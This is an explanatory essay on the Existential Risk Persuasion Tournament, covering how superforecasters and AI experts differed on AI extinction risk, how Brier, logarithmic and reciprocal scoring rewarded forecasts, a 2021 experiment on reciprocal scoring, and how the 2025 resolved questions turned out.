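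Part of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. A reader of the follow-up pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, whereas sceptics can point to the historical record. The two groups may therefore have reasoned differently partly because of the positions they were defending. Social ties also seem to have mattered, because participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds.

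The two groups were much closer on what might happen eventually. The concerned group's median probability that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 88%, and the sceptics' was 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

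## How forecasts were scored and paid for

The XPT's organisers held back part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the short-run questions would have answers. These bonuses depended on how accurate each forecast was, as Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For dates beyond 2030, the organisers paid participants for predicting what other participants would say. The well-known medians for AI extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, summarise participants' own beliefs, which they stated separately and without any payment for accuracy.

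### Scoring against events

The short-run bonuses used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, which depends only on p. The term before it is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Some researchers double the whole penalty, so that it runs from 0 to 2, but the best report stays the same.

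The rule is proper for small probabilities too, but it gives forecasters very little reason to get them right. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% has exaggerated tenfold, but this raises their expected penalty by only 0.000081. Someone who believes 50% and reports 60% raises theirs by 0.01, over 120 times as much. At $1,000 per point of penalty, the tenfold exaggeration would cost about eight cents on average.

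In their March 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues therefore recommended a logarithmic rule for existential risks. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes 0.1% but reports 1% lowers their expected score about a third as much as one who believes 50% but reports 60%. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability and then sees it happen scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Karger describes the XPT's rule only as a proper one, which could mean either of the two rules.

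Even with a logarithmic scoring rule, organisers would need hundreds of questions to tell whether a forecaster who says 1% or one who says 0.1% is right. Among 300 independent events, about three should happen if each has a 1% chance, and probably none if each has a 0.1% chance.

Some scholars wanted to penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger and colleagues rejected this because it would reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. They thought policymakers should receive unbiased forecasts and then weigh the two kinds of mistake themselves.

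### Paying people to predict one another

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked against what happens soon enough to reward the forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two independent teams and paying each person more the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Organisers can calculate the payments as soon as both teams have answered. The hope is that people who expect the other team to be careful and well informed will try to predict its median by working out the truth.

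Paying for agreement does not guarantee this. In an example from the 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because no one can do better by changing only their own answer.

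Karger and colleagues rule out the two low-effort equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves. This last assumption fits the XPT badly, because AI experts and superforecasters still gave very different answers on extinction after four months of discussion.

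The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. The 2021 paper's remedy is to make teams large. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This estimate may be too optimistic for AI, where some of the most relevant knowledge is inside companies that don't let staff share it.

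Another weakness is that good forecasters who expect poor answers from the others will predict those poor answers. Scott Alexander points out in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that participants need to be good forecasters, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it too. The method's designers planned to use superforecasters for this reason. Friends on different teams could also agree on a number in advance, although anonymity makes this harder.

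### The model behind reciprocal scoring

The 2021 paper includes a mathematical model of why honest effort could pay. Let θ be the true value that the organisers want to know. A forecaster chooses an amount of effort e, at a cost of C(e), and receives an estimate of θ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort brings a more precise estimate. The forecaster then submits a forecast f and receives a benefit of

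U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of all the forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the strength of the reward for being close to the others. The best report is

f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π)

E[θ] is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth, and E[f̄] is their best guess at the average forecast, both based on what they have learned. The 2021 paper leaves out the denominator, apparently by mistake, but the March 2022 plan includes it.

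In the model, forecasters have no reason to think other people's estimates are too high or too low, so their best guess at the average forecast is the same as their best estimate of the truth. They do best by reporting that estimate. A larger prize also makes more effort worthwhile.

The result changes when forecasters expect others to disagree with them. Suppose an AI expert believes the risk is 10% and expects the average forecast to be 2%. If α is 1 and π is 3, the expert's best report is (10% + 3 × 2%) / 4, or 4%, which would lead readers to underestimate how worried the expert was.

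### What the XPT paid for

The XPT's organisers asked participants for three numbers on each long-run question about existential risk. They gave their own probability, then predicted the superforecasters' median and the domain experts' median. The organisers paid for accuracy only on the two predicted medians.

The table below shows how this might work for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The medians are real, but the participants and their answers are invented. Each score is the sum of the two squared errors.

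| | Own forecast | Prediction for AI experts (median 3%) | Prediction for superforecasters (median 0.38%) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.00044 |
| Participant B | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.00010 |

Participant B has the smaller error and earns more. B would still earn more if B's own forecast were 50%, because the score does not use it. People could affect their pay by moving their own group's median, but one answer among 29 or 88 would rarely move it far. Teammates voted on who won the cash prizes for useful comments and explanations, so those prizes did not depend on the writer's own forecast about 2100 being right either. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has sometimes described the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised, but on those questions participants were paid for accuracy only in their predictions of other people's forecasts.

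This arrangement gave participants no financial reason to hide an unusual opinion about AI, but also no direct financial reason to think hard about their forecasts or avoid exaggerating them. In the March 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues predicted that people who saw a threat as imminent would be the most willing to overstate it, and would insist they were sincere. There is no evidence that the XPT's AI experts did this.

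The XPT paid participants for judging what other people believed, so the model's argument for honesty, which is about people paid to forecast the truth, doesn't apply to the 3% median. An AI expert could predict the superforecasters' median perfectly while thinking it far too low.

### The 2021 experiment

Reciprocal scoring did well when its designers tested it on questions whose answers would soon be known. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked members of an online survey panel to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided the participants into three groups, and 1,284 remained after they excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers.

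In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for the prizes, and its members knew that nobody would score their answers.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's median estimate, the value they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. The researchers standardised the errors so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower score meant a more accurate forecast.

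| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The Brier and reciprocal groups did almost equally well on the main measure, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also used people's estimates of how high or low each quantity might go, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Still, people seem to have worked about as hard under either rule, with median times of 44 minutes in the reciprocal group and 41 in the Brier group, compared with 37 in the control group.

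The method worked here partly because the superforecasters were more accurate than the other groups on the main measure, so someone trying to predict their answers was also trying to predict something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' or the AI experts' forecasts for 2100 are close to the truth. The questions were also about familiar quantities whose recent values participants could look up before forecasting a few weeks ahead, whereas no such figures exist for extinction from AI.

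The experiment's task also differed from the one that produced the XPT's headline numbers. People in the reciprocal group gave one paid answer to each question. The XPT's unpaid forecasts for 2100 are more like the control group's answers. However, XPT participants spent months on the subject and had to explain their reasoning to teammates, which may have made them more careful.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would have changed the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, and their answers agreed closely. Alexander thought their ranking of the policies looked roughly right compared with the best paper he knew on the subject, but he noted that the forecasters could have found the same paper and copied it. XPT participants could similarly have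 used the published estimates of AI risk listed on the question page to guess one another's answers.

### Who predicted the others best

In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower forecasts of AI risk. Among AI experts, the fifth with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Their median for extinction by 2050 was 0.08%, compared with 1.1%. That fifth was only about six people, so one or two of them could have changed its medians considerably. The best predictors among superforecasters also gave lower forecasts, with a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

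One explanation is that a general skill at judging evidence might make people better at predicting both other people and the future. If so, the lower forecasts made by people with this skill would deserve more weight. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts overall, but their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, where a general skill should also have helped.

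Familiarity explains this better, because superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. But if familiarity were all that mattered, the experts should have been better than superforecasters at predicting experts. They were not, perhaps because they came from several fields and many had probably never met. Familiarity also does not explain why less worried people did better within each group.

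That may be partly because people often assume that others think roughly as they do, which would explain why Karger and colleagues found the most worried participants overestimating other people's forecasts. The way squared errors work may also contribute. With an actual median of 3%, a worried expert who guesses 15% has a squared error of 0.0144, while a sceptic who guesses 0.1% has one of only 0.0008, despite being too low by a factor of 30. If the XPT used squared distances, as the 2021 paper proposed, sceptics had an advantage simply because the medians were close to zero.

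### The questions resolved by 2025

In its September 2025 check of the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups had expected slower AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI systems actually achieved.

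| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were closer on all four tests. This is weaker evidence of better judgement than four independent successes would be, because rapid progress in language models drove all four results, and someone who expected it would have done well on every test.

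The Olympiad result also shows how little the Brier score separates small probabilities. If the question is treated as yes-or-no, the penalty is 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.84 for the experts' forecast of 8.6%. The experts' penalty is only about an eighth lower, even though their probability was nearly four times as high. Logarithmic scoring would separate the two forecasts more clearly, with scores of −3.8 and −2.5.

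Experts did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which helped their scores on AI and hurt them on climate. This may be part of the reason the two groups' overall scores were so close.

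Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these methods did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat continuing the trend. Taking the median helps much less when people make the same mistake, as most participants did on AI progress, because their errors do not cancel out.

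In 2023, FRI cited evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but said it was unclear whether this holds for long-range questions. Its summary of the 2025 check does not report whether reciprocal scores correlated with accuracy on the 38 questions. But the check found no correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk, which is evidence against the idea that general skill made the best predictors of others' forecasts less worried about AI. If it had, the most accurate short-run forecasters should have been less worried too. With so few questions, though, the check could have missed a weak relationship.
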